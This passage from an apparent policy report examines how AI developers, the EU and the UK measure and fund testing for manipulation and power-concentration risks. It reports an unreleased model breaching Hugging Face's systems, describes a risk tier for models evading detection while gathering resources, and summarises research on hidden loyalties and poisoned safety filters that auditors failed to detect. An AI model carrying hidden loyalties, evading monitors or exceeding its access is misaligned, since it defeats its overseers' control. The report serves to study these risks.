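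Researchers who use V-Dem data commonly treat a total fall of at least 0.1 on its electoral democracy index as an episode of autocratisation, so a numerical cutoff is possible, but it would be hard to apply to an AI model. Hungary's decline averaged about 0.03 a year and had many causes, including new election rules and control of the media. Each score covers a whole country for a year, and V-Dem publishes it after that year ends. The index also gives equal falls in Luxembourg and India the same weight, and it was not designed to detect a company becoming more powerful than the governments around it.

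Experts' scores may also reflect their general mood. Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked instead at more objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline in democracy over the preceding decade. If specialists disagree about whether democracy has declined worldwide, they will struggle to attribute a change of a few hundredths in a score to one AI model.

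### Pricing democracy in growth and lives

Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson produced the best-known monetary estimate. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), they followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and compared those that became democratic with those that didn't. They controlled for fixed differences between countries and for recent growth, because economies often shrink just before a dictatorship falls. They estimated that democratisation raised GDP per person by about 20 per cent over the following 25 years.

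Suppose losing democracy eventually reduces a country's annual output by as much as gaining it adds. The loss would be $1 billion a year in an economy of $5 billion, and $6 trillion a year in one of $30 trillion. Almost any lasting national coup would then cause losses above $1 billion, so that threshold would barely separate severe cases from mild ones. A coup that narrowly failed would score close to zero, as a failed attempt to deceive voters does.

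Evaluators also need to know how much a model changes the chance of a coup. Davidson discussed an estimated likelihood of 10 per cent over 30 years in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, which is about 0.35 per cent a year. If the $30 trillion economy faced all of that risk, each year of exposure would reduce long-run annual output by an expected $21 billion. A model responsible for a tenth of the risk would account for $2.1 billion, and one responsible for a hundredth for $210 million. The 10 per cent figure is a judgement that is not based on any record of similar events, and nobody has a method for dividing it among models.

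Research on mortality has similar limits. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues (2019) found in a *Lancet* study of 170 countries that life expectancy at age 15, excluding deaths from HIV, rose by an average of 3 per cent in the ten years after a transition to democracy. They also associated the average country's increase in democratic experience over 20 years with about 10 per cent fewer deaths from cardiovascular disease. In a country with 300,000 such deaths a year, a change of that size would be 30,000 deaths, or 600 times the state laws' casualty threshold.

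These are associations across countries and decades. Governments that improve hospitals may also be the ones that hold fair elections, and no doctor can identify which patients died because of a change of regime. Democratic experience also builds up over many years, so the measure would barely change in the first months after a coup.

Both estimates could be much too low for the cases that worry Davidson and his co-authors. They are averages over past autocracies, and the worst cases were far worse than the average. China's famine of 1959 to 1961, about a decade after the Communist Party took power, killed tens of millions of people. The historical data also don't cover rulers who need almost nobody's cooperation, because past autocrats still needed soldiers, taxpayers and officials.

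Analysts could instead count everyone who loses power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10 per cent of the world's population, or about 820 million people, and is geographically widespread. A dictatorship over the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's people, would not qualify. Yet the paper's examples of catastrophic risks include authoritarian control over "hundreds of millions of people". It places a permanent totalitarian regime in a higher category because nobody could recover from it, so duration matters as well as the number of people affected. A few governments score damage to the democratic order separately instead of converting it into a count.

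### Severe, speculative or political

80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, mainly because the people in charge could use AI to entrench themselves and make any harm last. It knows of only a few dozen people working on AI-driven power concentration. But it is highly uncertain about the problem's scale and solutions, and thinks most people should for now bear the risk in mind instead of working on it directly.

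*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentrated power has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why courts, elections or other means of correction fail. These safeguards might hold. 80,000 Hours notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and that competition between developers could put equally strong models in many hands. But Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

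The risk of AI concentrating power is speculative, but so is the risk from biology, where the attack that accounts for most of the projected deaths has never happened. Biologists, however, can name the steps of an attack and test some of them in a laboratory. Meta's framework, as reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, covers only outcomes for which the company can define a threat scenario it can simulate. A tester can simulate a company network, but not whether a general would obey an illegal order or a supreme court would resist. Those responses depend on the country, so the same model could be much more dangerous in one country than in another.

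It is also hard to tell which requests are legitimate. In 2012, Hungary's government lowered the compulsory retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which removed many senior judges at once. A request to draft that law would look much like a request to draft an ordinary pension reform. To mark a model down for helping, an evaluator would have to judge the government's motives, and developers may not want to judge a government that buys their products or regulates them.

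These objections are strong against using model tests to predict coups. They are much weaker against checking whether a model is secretly loyal to someone, because that is a fact about the model. Evaluators can object to a loyalty hidden from the model's users without having a theory of democracy.

### Looking for hidden loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* uses "principal" for the person or organisation that benefits from an AI's secret loyalty, such as a foreign state or an executive at an AI company. In the one public case of something similar, users found in July 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said the behaviour was unintended and came from the model's information about its own origins.

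*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary by the same researchers, proposes using matched controls to test a model for loyalty to each of a list of likely principals. For example, a tester could ask a model to assess 500 company mergers, then repeat the requests with the suspected principal's company replaced by a similar rival. If the model approved 70 per cent of the first set and 50 per cent of the second, the tester would need to explain the 20-point gap. The gap would not prove a deliberate loyalty, because the model might have learned a favourable view from ordinary news coverage.

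The results so far favour the attacker. Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained versions of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model, to favour a principal under specific conditions. With a realistic level of access, auditors who could question the models but not inspect their internals failed to tell them apart from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for.

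Hidden loyalties are hard to detect partly because their triggers can be rare. If a loyalty appears in one conversation in 10,000, a tester who samples 1,000 conversations at random has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. If it needs a password, random sampling will almost certainly miss it. Broader loyalties, in which a model looks for its own opportunities to help the principal, should leave more evidence, but researchers don't yet know whether current methods can create them. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently.

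Inspecting a model's internals could help, though a tester would have to distinguish loyalty to a person from ordinary knowledge about them. Automated monitors can also be compromised. Bowers and colleagues (2026) found that 32 poisoned training examples were enough to plant a hidden trigger in one kind of safety filter. The research agenda therefore recommends that governments buy models from several companies and get evaluation tools from independent suppliers.

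### Asking models to help take power

Other researchers test whether models will knowingly help shift power. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 24 American and Chinese models 576 requests for such help, in settings from workplaces to governments, and 192 requests that models tend to refuse for other reasons. None of the power-shifting requests specified a method, so a model that refused could not be objecting to the method.

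| Request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| Make another party lose power | 14.5% |
| Take power from another party | 23.6% |
| – from an individual | 13.8% |
| – from a society | 41.3% |
| Control requests that shift no power | 20.3% |

The number of people who would lose power evidently affected the models' refusals, since refusals of the control requests did not rise with scale. But the models gave at least some help with nearly three-fifths of the requests to take power from a society. Average refusal rates ranged from about 1 to 35 per cent across models.

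The right refusal rate isn't obvious. An opposition party that wants to replace a government is also trying to take power, so refusing everything would be a poor result. Martorell and colleagues counted partial help as help and did not measure whether the help would have been useful. They also switched off the models' reasoning, which may have changed how often the models refused.

Instructions can also change a model's default answers. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models for authoritarian attitudes. All of them gave a substantial share of authoritarian answers to psychological questionnaires and a significantly lower share on more realistic tasks. A simple authoritarian instruction from the operator made 15 of the 17 promote such attitudes more.

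Refusal tests are least informative about the people best placed to misuse a model. A senior employee of an AI company may be able to use a version without refusal training, or to retrain the public one. The secret loyalties agenda therefore recommends strict controls on who can alter a model's training, with no exemption for executives. Evaluators would have to check those controls by examining the company's access records and security, because they can't test them by prompting the model.

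## How developers and the EU classify harmful manipulation

Evaluators can test persuasion far more easily than a coup. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to tracking persuasion in its models as one of four risks, alongside cyber attacks, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, then brought it back in May 2026 in a separate document, under the name harmful manipulation. The company defined catastrophe in deaths and dollars throughout, so these changes help show how much those measures explain its testing priorities.

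### Persuasion as a tracked risk

The 2023 framework set four levels of persuasive ability, each defined by comparison with people or their writing.

| Level | What the model's content can match | OpenAI's reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little impact |
| Medium | A typical op-ed, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | It would help biased journalism, voter drives and ordinary scams |
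| High | A "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Nothing human: it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | It could be a weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

OpenAI reasoned that highly persuasive content is usually rare because people need so much effort to produce it, whereas a model can produce content as persuasive as its abilities allow at almost no cost. The company would not release a model that still scored High after safeguards, or continue developing one that still scored Critical after them.

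In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o narrowly Medium for persuasion and Low for the other three risks. By 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had found that AI could out-persuade champion debaters and professional canvassers in typed conversations, a much higher standard than the randomly chosen person in the Medium definition. Nobody has tested a model against a "country-wide change agent". Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI would have had to decide whether beating champion debaters counted as High, and that decision could have determined whether it released a model.

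The same document defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death to "many individuals". The 2025 version kept the dollar figure and changed "many" to "thousands". OpenAI therefore tracked persuasion for 16 months while using a definition based on deaths and dollars. Measuring risk this way can't be the whole reason it stopped tracking persuasion, although "thousands" may be a stricter test than "many".

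### Which criterion excluded it

Since April 2025, OpenAI has tracked a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. Reasonable people could disagree about whether persuasion meets each one.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Why persuasion might fail | Why it might pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from frontier AI to severe harm | No AI influence operation is known to have done harm on that scale | False beliefs about vaccines can kill thousands |
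| Measurable | Evaluations that closely track the potential for severe harm | Experiments measure changes of mind, not harm | Those changes are easier to measure than help with a biological weapon |
| Severe | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A manipulated election has no agreed value in either unit | A Canadian simulation linked 2,800 deaths to one belief |
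| Net new | An outcome that was impossible at that scale or cost, or for that actor, with the tools of 2021 | States ran propaganda campaigns long before 2021 | A model can hold thousands of individual conversations at once |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure could remedy | Opinions often move slowly, and opponents can reply | Voters who change their minds back cannot recast their votes |

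OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed to meet. It wrote that the framework covers risks that meet "a specific definition of severe harms", which a footnote defines with the death and dollar figures, and that persuasion did not "fit the criteria for inclusion". The footnote suggests that the unmet criterion was severity, but the plural "criteria" means it may have been any of the others.

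In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz said the only technical explanation he could find for leaving out persuasion was the requirement that a harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". He traced the requirement to Meta, whose framework OpenAI credits with partly informing its criteria. He conceded that if society can deal with a harm after it starts, that is a good reason to leave it out of a framework for the worst risks. But he objected that people might not try to undo the effects of persuasion, because the model would have persuaded them not to. A model at the old Critical level for persuasion could presumably also convince people that it was not at that level.

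Current evidence suggests that most persuasion by AI is reversible. In the longest follow-up, most of the effect of one conversation had faded within ten months. That supports OpenAI's position on existing models, but Mowshowitz is arguing about future ones, and the framework is meant to prepare for capabilities before they arrive. A temporary change of mind can also have a lasting outcome. If a false story sways enough voters on polling day to change the result, the winner still takes office even if those voters later learn the truth.

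OpenAI's treatment of other risks is better evidence that severity mattered. In the same revision, it created Research Categories for capabilities that don't meet all the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. It put nuclear and radiological risks there, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. If persuasion didn't meet the criteria only because it was hard to measure or slow to do damage, it would have belonged there too, but OpenAI left it off both lists. Either the company doubted that persuasion could contribute to harm on the required scale, or it had decided, regardless of the criteria, that other teams should handle it.

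In applying its severity test, OpenAI accepted a plausible account of severe harm in place of a number for AI self-improvement but not for persuasion. Of the three categories it tracks, only biology has an estimated toll, of "millions of deaths". For cyber attacks, OpenAI refers to a possible "catastrophe" without giving a figure. For self-improvement, it warns that new capabilities could arrive faster than the company can oversee them, a danger at least as hard to measure in deaths or dollars as a rigged election.

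### OpenAI's alternative and its critics

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would still handle persuasion, using its Model Spec (the public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. Its examples were its work with C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording where digital content came from, and its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

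A provenance label can show that a video is synthetic, but it does nothing about a chatbot that wins an argument with selective facts. OpenAI's Model Spec does apply to such a conversation. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company reorganised the document in October 2026 and left its red lines unchanged. But the Model Spec's rules on how a model should behave do not commit OpenAI to stronger safeguards once the model becomes persuasive enough, as a capability threshold would.

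Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions from outside the company. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, objected that the decision ignored context, because persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that offers tools against manipulated media, thought downgrading the risk was a mistake as models became more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply seeking revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might lower a risk's priority just as their models approached it. Persuasion was GPT-4o's highest-scoring risk category, which is consistent with that worry, but the timing does not establish the company's motive.

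An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the change. The researcher thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, which is hard to evaluate before release and more "amorphous and ambivalent" than help with a weapon or a cyber attack. Persuasion experiments support this view because their scores do not distinguish helpful persuasion from harmful persuasion, so a strict limit on the score would also block useful models.

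### The EU names the risk

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing it is voluntary. That spring, Goldman and Kahn reported, some members of the European Parliament had complained about a draft that turned mandatory testing for disinformation and threats to democracy into a voluntary consideration. The final version names four risks that every signatory must assess:

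- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- cyber offence;
- loss of control;
- harmful manipulation.

The Code's definition of manipulation covers persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, particularly in multi-turn conversations and where people cannot reasonably detect the influence. Like the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, it sets no casualty or monetary threshold.

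Signatories to the Code are expected to define measurable tiers of capability for each named risk, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Companies choose the tiers themselves.

### Manipulation in OpenAI's 2026 framework

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how it meets the requirements of California's SB 53 and the EU Code. It still uses its Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks. The new framework covers the same four risks as the EU Code, including manipulation. SB 53 cannot be the reason manipulation is included, because persuasion matches none of the routes to harm that the law lists.

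OpenAI took the thresholds in its definition of systemic risk from California. The definition includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but leaves out the serious injuries that California also counts. Because the definition "includes" these incidents but isn't limited to them, manipulation can qualify as a systemic risk without reaching either threshold.

| Risk | Does OpenAI estimate severity and probability? | Capability tiers |
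|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Yes | Three |
| Cyber offence | Yes | Three |
| Loss of control | Yes | Three, mostly exploratory |
| Harmful manipulation | Not yet | None |

OpenAI says its approach to manipulation is exploratory because the field is new, but it published tiers for loss of control even though it calls most of them exploratory too. The top tier describes a model that can avoid detection while gathering resources despite active countermeasures. OpenAI could have written equally tentative tiers for manipulation, or started from the four levels it published in 2023.

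OpenAI reviews its tiers for each risk when it decides whether the remaining danger is low enough to release a model, but it has no tiers for manipulation. It has also sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out, as it did with GPT-5 and help for novices in biology. It cannot take the same precaution with manipulation until it defines a threshold. On a plain reading, OpenAI's framework also falls short of the Code's request for measurable tiers, though European regulators may accept an interim approach while the science develops.

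OpenAI's main argument is that monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than evaluating models beforehand. Its own investigations give some support for this. The Russian operators behind the fake Latin American think tank used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, so testing how well the model persuades volunteers would have revealed little about the danger, and only monitoring could show who was using the model and for what.

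The argument for monitoring instead of pre-release testing is weaker for persuasion that happens inside a conversation. OpenAI's definition of manipulation emphasises influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, which leave accounts and patterns for investigators to find. The EU's definition also stresses extended conversations, which researchers can readily study before release. Monitoring also starts only once people are using the model, and OpenAI cannot monitor a campaign that runs on another developer's open-weight model. For biological and cyber capabilities, OpenAI uses both methods, testing models before release and monitoring their use afterwards.

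OpenAI may yet change its position. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in response to two events. An unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had found signs that another of its models, Astra, might be critically dangerous in cyber attacks. The plans in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cover monitoring, alignment and security, but not persuasion. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 framework, and the company does not appear to have published a successor by early December.

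### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind introduced a "critical capability level" (its term for a capability threshold) for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presents the new level as building on the company's own research. European rules may also have played a part, since the Code had come out two months earlier.

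Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps the threshold and still labels it exploratory. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists this April 2026 version as the latest. A model reaches the threshold if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour.
2. It can do so in "identified high stakes contexts", which the framework does not list.
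3. The change happens over the course of interactions with the model.
4. The result would reasonably be additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

Google sets an "alert threshold" that a model should reach before the full threshold, based on test results, expert judgement and other evidence. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the full threshold and prepare a response. The response may include safeguards, and staff can also move the alert threshold if the model still seems far from the full one. A model that reaches the full threshold needs a safety case before external release.

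A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed a new suite of evaluations, including some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) links the threshold to its human study, which compared AI conversations to one-sided information cards. The cards roughly match the fourth condition because they show how much people would be influenced without generative AI.

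A study like this cannot show whether the harm is "severe". Suppose 20 in 100 people would make a bad investment after reading the cards, and a conversation with the model doubles the odds, raising the share to about 33 in 100. If each additional investor loses $1,000, the average added loss is about $133 per conversation, and the total would reach $1 billion after 7.5 million conversations. Reaching $200 billion, the lowest reading of OpenAI's definition of "severe", would take 1.5 billion conversations. The experiment measures only the change in odds, so Google would have to estimate the losses and the number of conversations, then choose the figure that counts as severe.

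In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of its critical capability levels, including the one for manipulation. Because Google gives no figure for severe harm, outsiders can check the experiments behind that conclusion but can't tell how far below the threshold the model was.

Google's explanation of its security measures overlaps with OpenAI's reasons for dropping persuasion. Google expects manipulation to cause harm relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. It uses these points to argue against very expensive protection for the model's weights but, unlike OpenAI, keeps the risk in its framework.

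Version 3.1 also introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for models that might evade human control, but none for manipulation or cyber attacks. Under the framework, a model that reaches none of the levels counts as an acceptable risk. A model that could help swindlers on a significant but not severe scale would therefore not trigger the special safeguards for manipulation or cyber attacks, although Google's ordinary safety policies would still apply. A GovAI researcher's commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the lower levels but criticises Google for not explaining what separates significant from severe harm.

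### Anthropic and a Chinese laboratory

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no capability threshold for manipulation. In the October 2024 version, the company acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be risky but thought the capability was too poorly understood to include in its commitments. Its usage rules separately ban influence operations. Anthropic's position resembles OpenAI's in practice, though Anthropic cited a lack of understanding rather than a definition of severe harm.

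Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, sets thresholds for persuasion. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk. Most of the models it tested had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, while none had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. The researchers chose each line separately, and the two lines do not represent equal amounts of harm, so the results don't show that persuasion is the greater danger. The framework shows that a laboratory can include persuasion in the same warning system as cyber attacks without first counting deaths or dollars. An update in February 2026 kept persuasion among the risks tested.

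### A name without a measurable threshold

| Document | Place of manipulation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Outside the framework | None |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | One of four risks | None |
| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework*, April 2026 | One of three misuse risks | One exploratory level, with "severe" undefined |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, July 2026 | Outside the policy's thresholds | None |
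| Shanghai AI Laboratory, updated February 2026 | One of the risks tested | Warning line and red line |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | One of four named risks | Companies must set their own |

OpenAI's two documents come close to a natural experiment. The newer one has much lower casualty and monetary thresholds and names manipulation as a risk, but OpenAI still has not produced even a rough set of tiers for it. This suggests that high thresholds were not the only obstacle.

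OpenAI's earlier work may be part of the explanation. Its upper two tiers for cyber attacks and for biological and chemical weapons repeat the High and Critical thresholds of its April 2025 framework almost word for word. When European rules required the company to address manipulation, it had no current threshold to copy, because it had removed persuasion from its framework a year earlier. That cannot be the full explanation, since OpenAI wrote new tiers for much of the loss of control category. The other reason is that OpenAI thinks monitoring suits manipulation better than testing, and the EU Code has not so far changed that view.

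## Where the money and the tests go

Budgets and published tests are more direct evidence of testing effort than policies are, because a company or regulator can name a risk in a policy and then spend almost nothing on testing for it. Each still captures only part of that effort. Contract values leave out work by an agency's own staff, and counting test questions gives one exam question the same weight as a simulated attack that takes a model hours.

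### Six lots from the European AI Office

In 2025 the European AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, sought contractors to help it assess the risks of those models. The European Commission's tender notice, *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, describes six lots. Five each cover one type of risk, and the sixth funds software to test AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves.

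| Lot | Reported value | Share of the five risk lots |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | €1.8 million | 22.5% |
| Cyber offence | €2 million | 25% |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | 22.5% |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | 15% |
| Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | 15% |
| Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | – |

The Commission's description gives no amounts, so the lot values here come from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post by SamuelK (2025), who works in EU procurement support. They add up to the €9.08 million total in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. However, *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* (2025), a July listing on the tender website licitatia.ro, gives a total of €9.33 million, so at least one lot's value may have changed. Even if the whole €250,000 difference went to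 the manipulation lot, it would be worth €1.45 million, still less than the lots for weapons, cyber or loss of control.

The 15 per cent for manipulation alone is the safer estimate of the share for persuasion. Adding the sociotechnical lot brings the total to €2.4 million, more than any other single lot. But the sociotechnical lot covers bias, discrimination, and threats to health and free speech, and perhaps little of it concerns persuasion.

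The AI Act has no casualty or monetary threshold, yet the testing budget for manipulation is only 60 per cent as large as the one for cyber. This suggests that such thresholds are not the only reason manipulation gets less testing money, although under the Act it did get a budget of its own. The absence of a lot for concentration of power is even harder to explain by thresholds, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to society as a whole. The loss of control lot covers AI systems that escape human direction, but not people who use systems they control to take over a state.

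The differences between lots could reflect costs as well as priorities. Contractors for all five risks do similar work. They model the risk in workshops, propose thresholds, build evaluations that only the Commission can see, and run complex tests on request, including uplift studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. But the scope varies by lot, and a persuasion experiment may cost less than testing whether a model can help with a weapon.

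None of the budgets is large. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), six organisations will share the weapons work over three years. The reported value works out to €600,000 a year, an average of €100,000 per organisation. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, will also red-team models for the manipulation lot. The consultancy Technopolis Group has won work on sociotechnical risks.

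### British and American contracts

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and its contracts are public. They show substantial spending on cyber and biological risks, but most of the money for outside work on persuasion is in budgets that cover several subjects.

| Purpose | Value | Domain |
|---|---|---|
| Research and evaluations, from July 2025 | £5 million | Cyber and autonomous capabilities |
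| Support for evaluations | £950,000 | Chemistry and biology |
| Human uplift studies, from January 2025 | £692,955 | Cyber |
| Participants for 40 to 60 human studies | £5 million | Several |
| Planned evaluations, research and testing | £19.5 million | Nine areas, including persuasion and deception |

The first contract, DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), was worth twice the department's initial estimate. DSIT separately bought the cyber uplift studies, which were to measure how much AI helps attackers of varying ability (DSIT, 2025). For chemistry and biology, AISI wanted help with uplift studies and with calibrating automated graders. A Find a Tender notice records a £950,000 award to Deloitte in February 2025, apparently for this work. Deloitte expected to pay a subcontractor 9 per cent of this, about £85,000, for laboratory studies.

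None of these three contracts is for persuasion, but a 2026 job advert from UK AISI describes a Human Influence team that studies how frontier models change people's attitudes and behaviour, including through persuasion, manipulation and deception. Procurement notices don't show the salaries of such a team, so an institute that runs persuasion experiments itself and hires outsiders for network attacks would appear from its contracts to care mainly about cyber.

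In its contract for study participants, however, AISI planned about 20 uplift studies, with an average of 200 people for four hours each. It also planned 20 to 40 studies of "human impacts", a category that probably includes persuasion, most with about 1,000 people for 10 to 90 minutes each. The uplift studies would involve about 4,000 people and take 16,000 hours of their time, while the impact studies would involve 20,000 to 40,000 people and take 3,300 to 60,000 hours. The impact studies would therefore involve more people, but either type could take more hours.

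The £19.5 million procurement on Find a Tender lists persuasion and deception alongside chemistry and biology, cyber misuse and autonomous systems. It is a single lot, so the total doesn't show how much each area would get.

There is less evidence about the American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). SecureBio (2026), a member of the European weapons consortium, reports that it had earlier won a CAISI contract for biological evaluations. One contract isn't enough to show that CAISI puts biology ahead of other risks.

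### Why 88 per cent of benchmark questions seem to cover manipulation

Public benchmarks appear to show the opposite pattern. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks. A language model labelled each question with the abilities and tendencies from the EU Code of Practice that it tested, such as "offensive cyber capabilities" or "tendency to hallucinate" (to state false things as fact). On a sample of 597 questions, the model's labels agreed well with human experts' labels. The Code does not match these abilities and tendencies to its four named risks, so the researchers then did so themselves.

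| Risk | Labels assigned to it | As a share of all questions | Labels for the most direct ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 (manipulating, persuading or deceiving) |
| Weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 (weapons capabilities) |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 (offensive cyber capabilities) |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 (evading human oversight) |

Hallucination (104,640 labels) and discriminatory bias (56,249) make up almost all of the 88.2 per cent. That figure is too high as a share of questions because the 171,846 is a sum of five label counts, which counts a question twice if it has two of the labels. Since 104,640 questions have the hallucination label, the true share is between 54 and 88 per cent.

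Most of the hallucination labels come from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions. The mapping counts a wrong answer to a chemistry question as a hallucination, and therefore as evidence about manipulation, even though a model can be bad at chemistry without being manipulative. The bias questions come mainly from one benchmark that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question is ambiguous. A prejudiced model could certainly make propaganda worse, but this benchmark doesn't measure whether anyone would believe the propaganda.

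Hallucination has some connection to persuasion, since the more persuasive models in the British experiments also made more false claims. A benchmark such as TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, could help explain why, but a model can also mislead people with accurate claims.

The 642 labels for manipulation, persuasion or deception are a better guide, and they cover only 0.3 per cent of the questions. Manipulation still comes first on this narrower count, with 21 times as many labels as cyber and 38 times as many as weapons. But the benchmarks only score a model's answers, so none of these questions measures whether a person changed their mind.

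The counts for weapons and cyber are also a poor measure of developers' testing effort. MMLU, which was designed to test knowledge, supplies 59 per cent of all the questions. Prandi and colleagues list SecureBio's tests among those that OpenAI and Anthropic use, but did not include them in the six. They also acknowledge that companies commission specialised and often confidential evaluations. The count leaves out laboratory trials and simulated attacks on company networks.

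The study shows that a company could report a very large number of test questions under "manipulation" without testing persuasion. Prandi and colleagues attribute the concentration on hallucination and bias partly to older concerns about AI and partly to "methodological convenience". Reusing a set of exam questions is easier than finding out whether a conversation misled someone.

### Eleven benchmarks that nobody has to believe

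A newer collection is skewed the same way. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that grades 18 models on the Code's four risks. It uses benchmarks chosen for their relevance to each risk, so exam questions do not dominate the total.

The expanded dashboard lists 20 benchmarks, counting each once, although the paper refers to 19. Eleven test manipulation, five cyber, three weapons and one loss of control. Three of the eight cyber and weapons benchmarks are diagnostic and don't affect the grades, so manipulation accounts for 11 of the 17 that do.

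The 11 tests measure quite different things. Six cover a model's attitude to rights or autocracy, such as whether it rates democratic leaders above autocratic ones or agrees with statements from a psychological test of authoritarianism. These are arguably as relevant to concentration of power as to manipulation. PersuSafety is closer to manipulation, since it tests whether a model will agree to act as a persuader for an unethical goal. DarkBench tests for conversations in which a model flatters users or steers them into staying longer.

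The persuasion entries all score what a model writes. A model that refuses to produce propaganda gets a good grade, and one that agrees gets a bad grade even if its propaganda would convince nobody. The cyber entries have a similar weakness, since AgentHarm checks whether a model agrees to a criminal job but gives it no tools to finish the job. For cyber, however, an evaluator can also run a simulated attack and see whether it succeeds, while the equivalent test for persuasion needs human participants.

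This collection has more public benchmarks on manipulation than on cyber attacks, so the number of public tests doesn't explain why OpenAI could set capability tiers for cyber attacks but not for manipulation. The manipulation benchmarks mostly test a model's willingness to help or its attitudes, while a capability threshold needs a measure of what the model can achieve.

### Do the units explain the pattern?

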